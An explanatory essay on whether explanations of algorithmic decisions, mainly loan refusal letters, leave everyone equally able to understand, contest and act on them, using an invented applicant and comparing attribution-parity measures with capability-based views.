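# Epistemic fairness in explanations: whether everyone can equally understand, contest and act on an algorithmic decision

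## Algorithmic decisions, explanations and what people do with them

Banks, employers and public agencies use statistical models to decide, or largely decide, who gets a loan, a job interview or a benefit. Applicants who are turned down may receive an explanation, such as a letter with reasons, a ranking of the factors that counted, or advice on what to change. Epistemic fairness is one proposed standard for these explanations. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, use the term for explanations that leave everyone subject to such decisions equally able to understand, contest and act on them. A rival standard requires that explanations not vary with a recipient's race, sex or similar traits. Some critics doubt that explanations are the right place to look for fairness.

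Ruth, an invented applicant, asks her bank for a car loan, and the bank refuses. Its model starts every applicant at 28 points. It adds a point for each 500 dollars of savings, each 1,000 dollars of yearly income and each year in the current job, and subtracts one for each 1,000 dollars of debt. Applicants with at least 60 points get the loan, and Ruth has 56. Her file shows debts of 9,000 dollars, although she paid off 4,000 of that last year, and neither she nor the bank has noticed the mistake. With the correct figure, she would have had 60 points.

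### Three explanations of one refusal

A feature attribution gives each input a score for how much it moved the decision. These scores require a comparison, because "her savings lost her six points" only makes sense relative to another applicant's savings. The table compares Ruth with two reference applicants.

| Factor | Ruth's file | Average approved applicant | Effect on Ruth's points | Average applicant who just reached 60 | Effect on Ruth's points |
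|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 1,000 | 4,000 | −6 | 2,000 | −2 |
| Debt | 9,000 | 4,000 | −5 | 6,000 | −3 |
| Years in job | 1 | 4 | −3 | 1 | 0 |
| Yearly income | 34,000 | 32,000 | +2 | 33,000 | +1 |
| Total | 56 | 68 | −12 | 60 | −4 |

Ruth's main problem is her savings if she is compared with the average approved applicant, but her debt if she is compared with people who barely passed. Both columns describe the model correctly. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue that a refusal should be explained using a reference close to the pass mark, because the applicant wants to know where she fell short of qualifying, and a comparison with someone who passed comfortably shows this poorly. They examine a procedure that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing the reasons in refusal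 letters. The procedure allows a reference at the pass mark, but the researchers illustrated it with a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each factor.

In Ruth's case the effects add up, but in most machine-learning models the effect of one factor depends on the others, so the software needs a rule for dividing joint effects. The usual choice is the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory that is the basis of the popular attribution method SHAP. In the Wells Fargo version, the software starts from the reference applicant, switches the factors to the real applicant's values one at a time, records how much each switch changes the score, and averages the results over every possible order. If two factors do harm only in combination, each is assigned half the harm.

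A counterfactual explanation names a change to the inputs that would have changed the decision. Ruth's might read, "With 2,000 more in savings you would have been approved." This is easy to check by hand, since an extra 2,000 dollars adds four points. When nobody can do the sum by hand, software searches for the altered application. In a standard formulation, which Popoola and Sheppard take from Wachter and colleagues, the software looks for the application x′ that minimises λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′), where f(x′) is the score of the altered application, y′ is the score it should reach, and d measures how far it departs from the real application x. The weight λ sets the balance between reaching the target score and staying close to x.

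Which counterfactual is nearest then depends on d. Ruth would also have passed with 4,000 less debt, with 4,000 more income or after four more years in her job, and nothing in the model determines which of these changes is the smallest. A recipient may not want the smallest change anyway. In a pilot study for *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), 20 crowd-workers chose among counterfactuals, and their preferred one matched the nearest one in only 63.81% of cases. The sample is small, but the result fits common sense, since people differ in what they find hard to change.

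Attributions and counterfactuals are usually post-hoc explanations, which means that a separate method produces them after the decision by feeding altered applications into the model and recording the outputs. Ruth's bank could instead read the explanation directly from its points table, but a bank whose model consists of hundreds of decision trees needs the separate method. It then matters how closely the explanation matches what the model does, a property known as fidelity or faithfulness.

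Even a correct counterfactual can mislead. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical 32-year-old applicant whose bank advises her to raise her account balance from 4,000 to 14,000 dollars. She plans to save 5,000 a year and reapply at 34, assuming that overshooting the target cannot hurt and that being older makes no difference. She is probably right if the model is simple, but a complex model may approve only applicants within a narrow range of values, and she cannot tell which kind the bank uses. The paper also derives the conditions attached to one piece of advice from a decision tree trained on German credit data. Saving 100 marks would work as long as the applicant did not also open a checking account, though a change of job or in the number of dependants might undo it as well.

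Most refused borrowers in the United States see something plainer, a letter with a short list of "principal reasons", which lending law requires. The regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), states in its official *Comment for 1002.9* that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must be factors the lender actually scored, even if their connection with creditworthiness is unclear (the CFPB's example is "age of automobile"). But the lender does not have to describe how or why a factor counted, so a letter may list "length of residence" without stating that the residence was too short. Ruth's letter could therefore list only savings and existing debt, without amounts or a pass mark.

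Shortening a list of attributions can also remove the most useful entry. Shanklin and colleagues construct a case in which a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only when both are present. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. The Shapley rule assigns 2 each to credit history and credit use, so a letter with room for two reasons names the missed payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by the full 4, more than any other single correction. If the figure for credit use was a clerical error, the letter gives the applicant no reason to check it. Shanklin and colleagues do not conclude that letters should rank factors by the effect of correcting each one alone. That ranking would miss both factors when either is enough to trigger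 a penalty, because correcting only one would leave the penalty in place.

Language models can now turn attribution scores into fluent letters. In an example from *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 used SHAP scores to write a letter explaining a loan refusal. The letter gives the applicant's estimated risk as 70%, against a limit of 25%, and names the loan's 48-month term as the strongest factor. It then recommends a term nearer 18 months, the average among approved applicants. The letter passed every check of its figures, their direction and their order, but those checks did not cover the recommendation. Attribution scores measure how much the long term contributed to this refusal. Testing whether an 18-month term would lead to approval requires a counterfactual.

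### Understanding, contesting and recourse

Ruth may only want to know why the bank refused her. More often, people want to understand a decision so they can do something about it. Ruth can accept the refusal and change her situation so that a later decision comes out differently, which the literature calls recourse. Or she can contest the refusal by arguing that it was wrong and trying to have it reversed.

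*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes recourse from contesting by what the person presumes about the decision. Someone seeking recourse presumes that it is right, so Ruth would accept the model's prediction that she would not repay and look for changes that would both get her approved and make her a reliable borrower. Someone contesting it presumes that it may be wrong, so Ruth would maintain that she would have repaid without any changes and look for evidence to correct the decision.

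"Wrong" can mean two things here. Freiesleben and colleagues call a decision normatively incorrect if it misjudges whether the person will repay, which is the fact the lender cares about. They call it epistemically incorrect if it misjudges what the person's true data warrant. Suppose the bank lends whenever the probability of repayment, given an applicant's data, exceeds some threshold. A refusal is then epistemically incorrect if the real probability, calculated from accurate data, is above that threshold. An applicant refused with 56 points and an error-free file might still have repaid, but nobody can observe that on the day of the decision. Ruth's complaint is easier to prove, because if the bank stands by its model, it has to concede that the model would have approved her on the correct figures.

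Freiesleben and colleagues think three kinds of evidence should persuade a lender by the lender's own standards: a wrong entry in the file, relevant information that the model never considered, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job, and proof that other equally good models built by the same process disagree about the case. They do not include ordinary explanations. For example, a decision tree they trained on German credit data refused an applicant whom it would have approved for a slightly larger loan, 1,382 instead of 1,344. This looks absurd and does reveal a fault, but the fault may lie in the hypothetical approval, in which case the refusal was correct.

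Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, set a lower standard, under which the information only has to show a serious possibility of error, and so trigger a review, without settling the outcome. By that standard a strange counterfactual may be quite useful, and much of the apparent disagreement between the two papers comes from this difference in standards. Freiesleben and colleagues also mostly assume a lender who wants to get the decision right, whereas Huang and Grote regard contesting as adversarial, because an institution may prefer that nobody finds its errors and can choose, from the many true counterfactuals, one that doesn't reveal them. Recourse is cooperative by comparison, because the recipient accepts the decision as sound and the advice as honest.

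Huang and Grote therefore conclude that no single counterfactual can both advise a person and give them grounds for complaint. Advice must concern things the person can change, while grounds for complaint tend to concern things they can't, such as race or age. Their invented job applicant, Kenji, would have got the job either with one more year of experience or if he were white. Knowing about the experience helps him plan, but he needs to know about the race to contest the decision.

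The argument is convincing for discrimination but weaker for errors in the data. The explanation "With 4,000 less debt you would have been approved" would show a borrower who really owes the money what to pay off, and it would show Ruth where the mistake is. The savings counterfactual is equally true, but it would lead her to save for a loan she already qualified for.

As Shanklin and colleagues recount, US lawmakers wanted refusal letters both to discourage discrimination and to show consumers where an application fell short, so that they could improve it or correct errors. The sample letters in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* tell applicants that they can request a free copy of their credit report within 60 days and dispute any errors with the agency that compiled it. They also say that this agency played no part in the decision and cannot supply the reasons for it. So Ruth has to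 connect the word "debt" on her bank's list to a credit report that another company holds, find the outdated 4,000 dollars in it, and write to that company before she returns to the bank, steps that some people will find much easier than others.

### Protected groups, and what equal outcomes leave open

A protected group is defined by a trait, such as race, sex, age or disability, and nobody should be treated worse because of that trait. The traits covered vary from law to law. The notice in the CFPB sample letters lists race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age, and also covers people who get part of their income from public assistance.

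The best-known tests of algorithmic fairness compare outcomes between such groups. The simplest, statistical parity, is met when the bank approves the same share of each group. Others compare error rates. All of them use a list of predictions, sometimes alongside a record of who later repaid. An auditor could run them at a bank that explained nothing, so a good result doesn't show that the explanations are fair.

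Popoola and Sheppard describe two hypothetical loan applicants who are identical except for their protected group. The lender approves both, but the explanation for one shows heavy weight on her accumulated debt, while the explanation for the other shows generous credit for income. They take this to show that the model judges the two by different criteria, which a comparison of approvals would not reveal.

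The consequences are more tangible for refused applicants. Suppose another applicant, Paul, has the same file as Ruth, including the same stale debt, but belongs to a different protected group. The bank refuses both at 56 points, and its software happens to give Ruth the savings counterfactual and Paul the debt counterfactual. Paul knows he does not owe the money, so he disputes the entry and gets his loan, while Ruth starts saving.

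Now suppose that the bank sends both of them the same letter, with debt on the list. Paul's sister, an accountant, recognises the problem. Ruth reads English with difficulty and cannot take time off work to chase a credit agency. Paul is still the only one who gets a loan. A single pair of applicants does not show how a bank treats groups, but either pattern, repeated over thousands of letters, would leave one group with more reversed refusals than the other.

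The bank could remove the difference between the two counterfactuals without changing the difference between Ruth and Paul. It could also give Ruth more help than Paul, but then the explanations would differ. Or it could correct its files before refusing anyone, and neither of them would need an explanation to get the loan. The dispute is over whether fairness requires similar explanations, an equal ability to use them, or something other than explanations.

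## The view that fair explanations treat groups alike

A model can approve two groups at the same rate while using different criteria for each. Germino, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Difference*, illustrate this with neural networks that predict which law students will pass the bar exam on their first attempt. In two of these networks, the shares of men and women predicted to pass differed by less than 0.3 percentage points, so an audit that compared only outcomes would have cleared both. But one of them, produced by a standard technique for equalising outcomes, weighed the same record very differently for a man and a woman. Being male counted against a student, which offset an advantage that men gained from other factors. The other network, whose training also penalised differences in explanations, showed almost no such pattern. The researchers picked the best and worst networks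 from a single trial, so the example shows that the problem can occur but not how often.

Zhao, Wang and Derr (2023), in *Fairness and Explainability*, criticise research on bias for concentrating on results and neglecting the procedure behind them. Those who want explanations to be alike across groups give several reasons to care about the procedure. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, argue that a lender who evaluates men mainly on credit score and women mainly on employment history breaks the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, even if approval rates are balanced. Germino and colleagues point out that if a model penalises women more than men for debt and rewards them more for education than for income, women have an incentive to avoid debt and pursue degrees even at the expense of their earnings.

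This view also has a practical advantage, because software can compare explanations without anyone recruiting people for a study. An earlier approach asked members of the public which inputs a model could fairly use. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning*, object that such surveys are expensive, hard to extend to new tasks and may give different answers in different populations. Their test needs only a model, some data and an explanation method. On a single processor core, it took 85 seconds on average with SHAP and about a quarter of a second with faster methods, so a lender could run the test every time it retrains its model.

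### Conditional invariance

In their survey, Popoola and Sheppard give the view a general form, which they call conditional invariance. Let X be an applicant's data, A the protected group and E(X) the explanation. X_rel is the part of the data that is relevant to the task, without the protected trait or its proxies (inputs that stand in for the trait, as a postcode can for race). Explanations are fair if, for all groups a and b, all values x of the relevant data and every set S of possible explanations,

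P(E(X) ∈ S | X_rel = x, A = a) = P(E(X) ∈ S | X_rel = x, A = b).

This view requires that, among people who are alike in every relevant respect, any given explanation is equally common in each group. When the explanations are feature attributions, this condition is called attribution parity.

The condition concerns groups, so it can hold even though Ruth and Paul had identical files and received different counterfactuals. If the bank's software tossed a coin to choose between the savings and debt counterfactuals, both groups would get each one half the time, and the condition would hold. It fails if Paul's group gets the debt counterfactual more often than Ruth's.

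The verdict depends heavily on which data count as relevant, which the equation does not specify. For credit, Popoola and Sheppard admit only features that reflect the ability to repay, that lenders may legally use and that are not strong proxies. Income, credit score and length of employment qualify, while home address, school attended and some occupations usually do not. Someone who considers occupation a legitimate predictor of repayment could reach the opposite verdict from the same explanations.

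The survey also breaks the idea down into axioms, three of which compare explanations across groups:

- Axiom 1, process consistency: similar people from different groups get similar explanations. If d(x, x′) ≤ δ, then ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ ≤ ε(δ), where d measures how far apart two applicants are and ε(δ) is the largest difference in explanation allowed at that distance.
- Axiom 2, counterfactual stability: the explanation for one person stays about the same if only the protected trait changes, so E(x | A = a) ≈ E(x | A = b).
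- Axiom 3, distributional parity: the whole collection of explanations in one group resembles the whole collection in the other. The survey measures this with the Wasserstein distance, roughly the least amount of shifting that would turn one collection into the other.

A fourth axiom concerns the cost of recourse.

Axiom 3 is harder to defend than the other two because it drops the words "among people who are alike". Suppose one group carries more debt on average, perhaps because of past discrimination. Accurate explanations will then cite debt more often in that group. Conditional invariance allows this, but Axiom 3 counts a large enough difference as unfair. The lender can remove the difference only by using a model that relies less on debt or by sending letters that hide the role of debt. Whether the lender should do anything depends partly on where the difference comes from. Fahimi, State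 and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Explaining to Diagnosing*, find that existing research does not adequately separate bias that comes from the decision system from bias that reflects social inequality, although the two call for different responses.

### How the measures work

Suppose a model refuses two applicants who are alike except for their protected group, and the software attributes each refusal to three factors.

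| Factor | Applicant from group A | Applicant from group B | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +0.20 | +0.10 | 0.10 |
| Debt | −0.60 | −0.50 | 0.10 |
| Credit history | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| Total | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0.20 |

Both applicants get the same score, so comparing their decisions or even their scores shows no difference. But the same income raises the score more for the applicant from group A, and the same debt lowers it more. The attributions differ by 0.20 in total.

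EDiff, the measure that Germino and colleagues propose, uses artificial pairs of this kind. The software copies each applicant's file and changes only the recorded group. It computes attributions for both versions, takes the absolute difference for each factor, averages each factor's differences over all applicants and adds up the averages. If every pair had the attributions shown in the table, EDiff would be 0.20. The ideal value is zero, and the two law-school networks scored 0.43 and 0.03.

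Flipping the group makes it clear what caused the difference, but only if the model takes the protected trait as an input. Otherwise, the model receives the same inputs for both versions of each file, and EDiff is zero however heavily the model relies on postcodes. Popoola and Sheppard raise the related objection that someone whose race changes while their postcode stays the same may resemble hardly anyone in the real population, because people of different races often live in different places.

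They therefore pair each applicant with the most similar real person from the other group, judged on financial features alone. Both must also have the same recorded outcome, so that a real difference in creditworthiness is not mistaken for discrimination. Popoola and Sheppard acknowledge that this is difficult because lenders observe repayment only for the people they approved. The true outcome is unknown for refused applicants, who have the most use for an explanation.

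Wang and colleagues also match real people, but they compare the two sets of explanations as a whole. They draw 50 people at random from one group and find the most similar person in the other group for each, then do the same in the opposite direction. This gives 100 pairs and two sets of 100 attributions. The distance between the sets is the maximum mean discrepancy, which uses a function k(e, u) that is large when two attributions e and u are close together and small when they are far apart. Its square is

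average k within set 1 + average k within set 2 − 2 × average k between the sets.

If the model treats the groups alike, attributions are as similar across the two sets as within each set, and the result is close to zero. To judge whether a result is larger than chance would produce, the software shuffles the group labels many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the two sets are at least as far apart as the real ones. Wang and colleagues call a model unfair if the p-value is 0.05 or lower, and they read higher values as fairer.

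They tried this on nine datasets. Networks they built to be unfair scored between 0.000 and 0.012, and networks trained only on inputs with little connection to the protected trait mostly scored above 0.9. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they used attributions both to confirm that the unfair networks were unfair and to calculate the score meant to detect them. A second experiment avoids this circularity. They raised the weight on the protected trait by hand in simpler models, and the score fell steadily as the weight rose.

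The p-value is also an awkward measure of fairness. It depends on the number of pairs as well as the size of the difference, and in Wang and colleagues' own trials the test detected some unfair networks only once it had enough pairs. Poor matches, by contrast, can make a fair network look less fair. On a German credit dataset with only 200 test cases, a network built to be fair scored 0.525, which rose to 0.708 when the researchers could look for matches among all 1,000 cases. They recommend at least 1,000 people to choose from, which may be more than a small lender has.

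All these comparisons need a common reference because an explanation depends on its reference, as when Ruth's main problem changed with the applicant the bank compared her to. In an example from Popoola and Sheppard, one applicant earns 60,000 dollars in a group that averages 50,000, and another earns 62,000 in a group that averages 55,000. The first is 10,000 above their group's average and the second is 7,000 above theirs, so the lower earner seems to get more credit for income even if the model gives every dollar the same weight. If 50,000 is the reference for both, they are 10,000 and 12,000 above it. Popoola and Sheppard conclude that both members of a pair need the same reference, since separate ones add a spurious term that reflects differences between the groups rather than how the model treats them.

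Another of their papers, *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (2026), does the reverse. It explains each decision once against each group's average and penalises the model during training when the explanations differ. According to the survey, for a linear model the penalty is the sum of (w × D)² over all factors, where w is a factor's weight and D is the difference between the group averages among people with the same outcome. But w × D is the spurious term, so a model that gives everyone the same credit for each dollar of income is still penalised if one group earns more. This discourages lenders from using factors on which groups differ, which may be good policy but is not the same as treating like applicants alike. The reported reduction of 65 to 83% in explanation disparity across four datasets therefore doesn't by itself show that like applicants are treated more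 alike.

Training a model to equalise outcomes between groups does not reliably make its explanations more similar. Germino and colleagues ranked nine ways of training a model. A well-known method that constrains approval rates did much better on statistical parity than a network trained only for accuracy (an average rank of 3.9 against 6.6), but worse on EDiff (7.0 against 6.1). Three other methods for fair outcomes did slightly better on EDiff than the accuracy-only network. Training for EDiff alone produced the most similar explanations but some of the worst predictions, as one would expect, since a model that ignored its inputs would have the same explanation for every group. The researchers' preferred method therefore trains for accuracy, equal approval rates and similar explanations together.

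The reverse also occurs. Wang and colleagues trained an ordinary network to predict reoffending, and the share of people it labelled likely to reoffend differed by 24 percentage points between African-American defendants and others. They found no significant difference between the groups in how the network reached those predictions. In many of their other models the two kinds of fairness went together, so the survey overstates the finding by calling them "genuinely independent".

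### When explanations are less accurate for one group

If attributions match the model well for men and poorly for women, a difference between the two groups' attributions may come from the explanation method rather than the model. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, were among the first to measure such gaps in fidelity. They studied methods that explain a complex model by fitting a simple one to imitate it, and measured fidelity as how often the two models gave the same prediction. They compared the group with the lowest fidelity with the average for everyone.

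With LIME, a popular method that fits a linear model around each case, this gap ranged from 0.1 to 21.4 percentage points. The largest gap came from a neural network that predicted bar exam results for students from five racial groups. The gaps stayed below one point for models that predicted reoffending or deaths in intensive care. The group with the poorest explanations was not always a minority.

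SHAP had no gap when it used all the model's inputs, because its attributions then add up to the model's output by design. Limiting the explanations to fewer inputs created gaps for SHAP and widened LIME's. Refusal letters that give at most four reasons may have the same problem, although the experiments did not test letters.

To estimate the harm, Balagopalan and colleagues simulated an admissions officer who relies on a model and its explanations. Larger fidelity gaps led to larger differences in how accurately the simulated officer judged men and women, enough to get more than 200 of 60,000 applications wrong. The evidence for this harm is much weaker than the evidence for the gaps, because the simulation relied on assumptions about how explanations sway people that came from studies of a different task.

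In *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found that having too little data on some groups contributes less to the gaps than one might expect. In simulations with LIME, they varied one possible cause at a time. Shrinking one group's share of the training data produced a gap of at most 1.6 percentage points between the groups. The gap reached 27.63 points when the relationship between an input and the outcome differed between groups, as it would if long employment predicted repayment for men but not for women. On real income data, a larger share of the underrepresented group helped simple models but made little difference to neural networks. Collecting more data may therefore leave much of the gap between groups.

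### Why a clean audit is not a certificate

Post-hoc methods such as SHAP and LIME feed altered applications into a lender's model, and a dishonest lender can exploit this. Popoola and Sheppard describe an attack by Slack and colleagues, who paired a biased model with a harmless one and a detector. Altered applications often look unlike real ones, so the detector could recognise them and send them to the harmless model, while real applications went to the biased one. As a result, SHAP and LIME produced explanations of the harmless model.

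Popoola and Sheppard generalize this claim. They argue that for any explanation method with access only to a model's inputs and outputs, there is a fair model and an unfair model that the method cannot tell apart. The unfair model gives the fair model's answers wherever the method queries it, and its own answers elsewhere. They conclude that post-hoc methods are "structurally incapable of certifying procedural fairness". It is unclear from the survey how much of this earlier researchers had already proved, because the survey credits Anders and colleagues with an impossibility proof in one passage and with "specific attack constructions" in another.

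Taken literally, the claim is flawed. Conditional invariance is a condition on explanations, so two models with identical explanations for every applicant must either both meet it or both fail it. The claim makes sense only if "unfair" refers to how the model actually treats people. That reading makes it a stronger objection to the view, because it implies that a lender's explanations can satisfy attribution parity perfectly while the lender discriminates.

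The attack works only if the detector can distinguish the method's queries from real applications. It would not fool an auditor who resubmitted genuine past applications unchanged, though that auditor would learn only the decisions and not the reasoning. It is also no threat to a lender that honestly checks its own model, or to an auditor who can read the model directly, as anyone could with the points table at Ruth's bank. The problem mainly affects outsiders who must rely on the queries the lender allows.

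Honest explanations can misstate a model's treatment of groups too. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that when a simple model imitates a complex one, its approval gap between two groups differs from the original's by the difference between its average errors in those groups. Suppose a bank's model approves 60% of men and 60% of women, while the imitation approves 63% of the men and 56% of the women. The imitation's average errors are +3 and −4 points, so it shows a gap of 7 points where the model has none. Other errors could hide a real gap. If the errors cancel out within each group, the comparison between groups stays accurate even when many individual explanations are wrong.

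An audit of explanations can therefore justify a closer look at a lender, but a good result cannot clear one.

### Measures without a reader

These measures use only the data, the model and the explanation software, so the recipient counts only as a row of data with a group label. Suppose the lender in the invented example retrains its model, and both applicants now get +0.15 for income, −0.55 for debt and −0.10 for credit history. EDiff is then zero, even if one applicant sees that she should check the debt in her file while the other mistakes −0.55 for an amount of money. EDiff would also be zero if the lender sent everyone the same meaningless letter.

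Popoola and Sheppard accept this. They consider attribution parity necessary but not sufficient for epistemic fairness, which they make a separate, fifth axiom. They write that no current metric captures epistemic fairness and that measuring it requires studies with people.

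## The view that fair explanations give everyone equal ability

Epistemic fairness starts from the observation that two people can receive the same explanation and differ in what they can do with it. Popoola and Sheppard write that explanations have an "enabling" function as well as an informational one, so they judge an explanation by whether people can use it. Their Axiom 5 requires that the ability to comprehend, contest and act on an explanation be equitable across demographic groups.

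Popoola and Sheppard's survey describes the idea in several ways that are not equivalent. In one passage, people need equal ability; in another, they need "equivalent epistemic access" to the information they require. Suppose Ruth knows that another 2,000 dollars of savings would get her the loan, but her rent leaves her nothing to save. She has access to the information but cannot act on it. Popoola and Sheppard count advice that people cannot follow as a violation, so ability is the better reading. It is also more demanding, because a bank can rewrite a letter but has little influence over Ruth's rent.

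### The argument in steps

Popoola and Sheppard do not set out their reasoning formally. A reconstruction needs six steps:

1. Institutions owe people explanations so that they can do something with them, namely understand a decision, contest it or act on it.
2. When an institution owes people something for a purpose, its fairness depends on how well the thing serves that purpose for each of them.
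3. The same explanation can leave people in different groups unequally able to understand, contest or act.
4. So equality of explanations is not the equality that matters.
5. Explanations should serve their purpose equally well for everyone.
6. So fair explanations give everyone equal ability.

Steps 1, 2 and 5 are moral claims, and step 3 is an empirical one. The weakest form of the empirical claim is obvious, since a letter in English is no use to someone who cannot read English. The claim has practical importance only if the differences are large and correlate with group membership, which takes studies to establish.

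Someone could accept step 4 but reject step 6, agreeing that explanations matter for what people can do with them but holding that everyone should be able to do enough, even if some can do more. Several of the philosophers whose work supports the equal-ability view take this position.

The argument also counts against Popoola and Sheppard's view that attribution parity is necessary for epistemic fairness, since none of these steps requires it. If two groups received different attributions and could use them equally well, the explanations would satisfy Axiom 5. Attribution parity may still matter for a separate reason, because a difference can reveal that a model judges groups by different criteria.

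### What explanations are for

Jongepier and Keymolen point out in *Explanation and agency* that research on explainable AI has paid much less attention to why decisions should be explainable than to how to explain them. Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation*, answers that people need explanations for "informed self-advocacy", a cluster of abilities that lets them have a say in the rules, plan to meet them, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. Planning is close to recourse, and holding decision-makers to account is close to contesting. Vredenburgh thinks people have a strong claim to these abilities when an institution has power over them that they cannot realistically avoid.

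Vredenburgh discusses Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skilled service jobs in 2012 and 2013. He was qualified, but every employer rejected him after a personality test. A friend told Behm, who had bipolar disorder, that he had scored "red", the lowest result. His father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint with the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Vredenburgh imagines other Kyles whose fathers are not lawyers, and doubts that most of them would have complained. A layperson who hears about a low score cannot easily tell that using the test was objectionable.

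Vredenburgh uses the case to show that people need explanations as well as evidence of possible wrongdoing. The case also illustrates how the same information can leave people unequally able to contest a decision, though it is a thought experiment based on one applicant, not a measurement. Vredenburgh concludes that decision-makers should state the rule they applied and the main reasons for having it. A US refusal letter that lists "length of residence" without explaining how or why it counted would not meet this standard.

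Such an explanation can be quite general. An algorithm that the Australian government used to look for welfare overpayments assumed that people earned their income evenly over the year. Many claimants had seasonal or insecure work, so the algorithm credited them with income in periods when they had earned little or nothing. Once public campaigns had made the method known, people could correct mistaken debt notices without an explanation of their own case.

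Vredenburgh accepts that general explanations will not be enough for everyone. Simple ones may leave out what matters, while detailed ones are useful mainly to experts and people who can afford to hire them. Writing a personalised explanation for each recipient would cost too much. Vredenburgh instead proposes providing free experts and advocates, such as the caseworkers who used to tell welfare applicants in the US state of Indiana which paper or signature was missing. After the state automated the process, applicants received notices of "failure to cooperate" and had nobody to call.

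This strongly supports judging explanations by what people can do with them, but only partly supports equality. Vredenburgh holds that people must be equally well placed when an institution distributes important benefits under a norm of equal opportunity. For harms and entitlements, each person needs only an adequate opportunity to understand the rules, however well others understand them. Vredenburgh treats credit in the United States as an entitlement. The distinction is sensible, because if Ruth and Paul compete for one job, his better grasp of the criteria reduces her chances, whereas his car loan takes nothing from her. The case for equal ability is therefore easier to make in hiring than in lending.

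Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020), in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*, start from the plans people make. Someone may need a loan to buy a car, the car to reach a better job and the job to support a family, so one refusal can upset the whole plan. In a New Jersey study they cite, 42% of people with suspended driving licences reported losing their jobs. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano use "recourse" broadly, to include appeals against errors. They call it a "modally robust" good, meaning that it benefits people across a range of possible situations, as a friend would still help you if your luck changed. To have recourse in this sense, Ruth would need to be able to count on setting things right after the next bad decision as well, so one lucky reversal would not be enough.

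They point out that an explanation that only shows how a system decides does not provide recourse. Their suggested letter lists the changes that would lead to approval, tells people whom to contact if they believe they already meet these conditions, and gives everyone else a deadline for making the changes. If the listed change were a lower debt, this letter would work well for Ruth, because it would prompt her to ask whether she really owes the extra 4,000 dollars.

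Venkatasubramanian and Alfano add that society already distributes recourse unequally, since the wealthy can pay a lawyer to get rid of a parking ticket. But they prioritize helping the least well off rather than achieving equality. On their view, a reform that helped Ruth a little and Paul a lot could count as progress even though it widened the gap in ability between them.

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that a general right to explanations is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. Even if they are right, epistemic fairness could still require institutions that do give explanations, as US lenders must, to make them equally usable.

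### Why equal resources are not enough

The claim that fairness depends on what people can do with a thing, rather than on the thing itself, has a well-known precedent in the economist Amartya Sen's Tanner Lecture *Equality of What?* (1979). Sen criticised the philosopher John Rawls for judging how well off people are by their "primary goods", such as rights, opportunities and income. By that measure, a disabled person with an average income has no special claim, even if getting around costs them far more than it costs others. Sen granted that the measure might work if people were very similar, but their needs differ with their health, climate, working conditions and even body size. He saw an element of "fetishism" in Rawls's approach, because it treats advantage as a property of goods rather than a relationship between goods and people. He proposed instead to compare people's capabilities,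 meaning what they can do with what they have.

A refusal letter is a resource, much like income in Sen's example, and attribution parity compares letters. The case for considering what people can do with the resource may be even stronger for letters, because income has many uses, while a refusal letter has few besides helping someone understand, contest or act on the decision.

Sen also argued against judging people's situations by how satisfied they are. A cheerful disabled person may be as happy as anyone else but still has a claim to assistance. Similarly, an applicant may be content with a polite letter that gives them no means of spotting an error. Popoola and Sheppard recommend that studies with recipients measure perceived fairness alongside comprehension, but Sen's argument suggests that perceived fairness is poor evidence of people's ability to understand, contest or act on a decision.

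The parallel is limited because Sen asked how to judge whether people are equal, which does not determine who should remove a given inequality. Ruth's difficulty with English may make her letter less useful, but that alone does not show that the bank, rather than a school or a public advice service, has to make up the difference.

In *Towards a Capabilities-Based Conception of Distributive Epistemic Justice*, Mudd and Bobadilla (2024) extend Sen's approach to cover knowledge. They object to theories that look only at how a society distributes information or access to it. Internet access and public libraries are of little value to people who are too poor to have the opportunity to use them. Following Sen, Mudd and Bobadilla use the term "conversion factors" for the personal, social and environmental circumstances that affect what someone can do with a resource. For Ruth and Paul, these would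 include reading skills, free time and an accountant in the family.

What Mudd and Bobadilla call "epistemic retrieval" is the ability closest to using an explanation. It covers finding information, interpreting it, seeking advice and knowing which sources to trust. They distinguish skills a person has developed from skills the person's circumstances allow them to use. Ruth may have the skill to check a credit report but be unable to do it because she cannot take time off work. Mudd and Bobadilla hold that justice requires both the skill and circumstances that allow its use.

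However, they want to secure only a minimum. They argue that epistemic justice requires everyone to have the capabilities for "minimal epistemic agency", and that public debate should decide what that includes. Once everyone has reached the minimum, their principle gives no reason to object to remaining inequalities, though they leave room for other principles that might. They therefore support measuring people's ability, but not the demand that it be equal.

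Other writers apply similar reasoning to algorithmic decisions. *From Explanation to Recommendation* argues that the capability approach offers plausible ethical standards for recourse. Fahimi and colleagues conclude that how well explanations can expose bias depends partly on their audiences' resources.

### Five ways in which ability could differ

Popoola and Sheppard name five ways in which explanations could serve groups unequally even when the attributions are the same. In setting these out, they cite research for every one except feasibility, and all five are still claims to test on people who receive such explanations:

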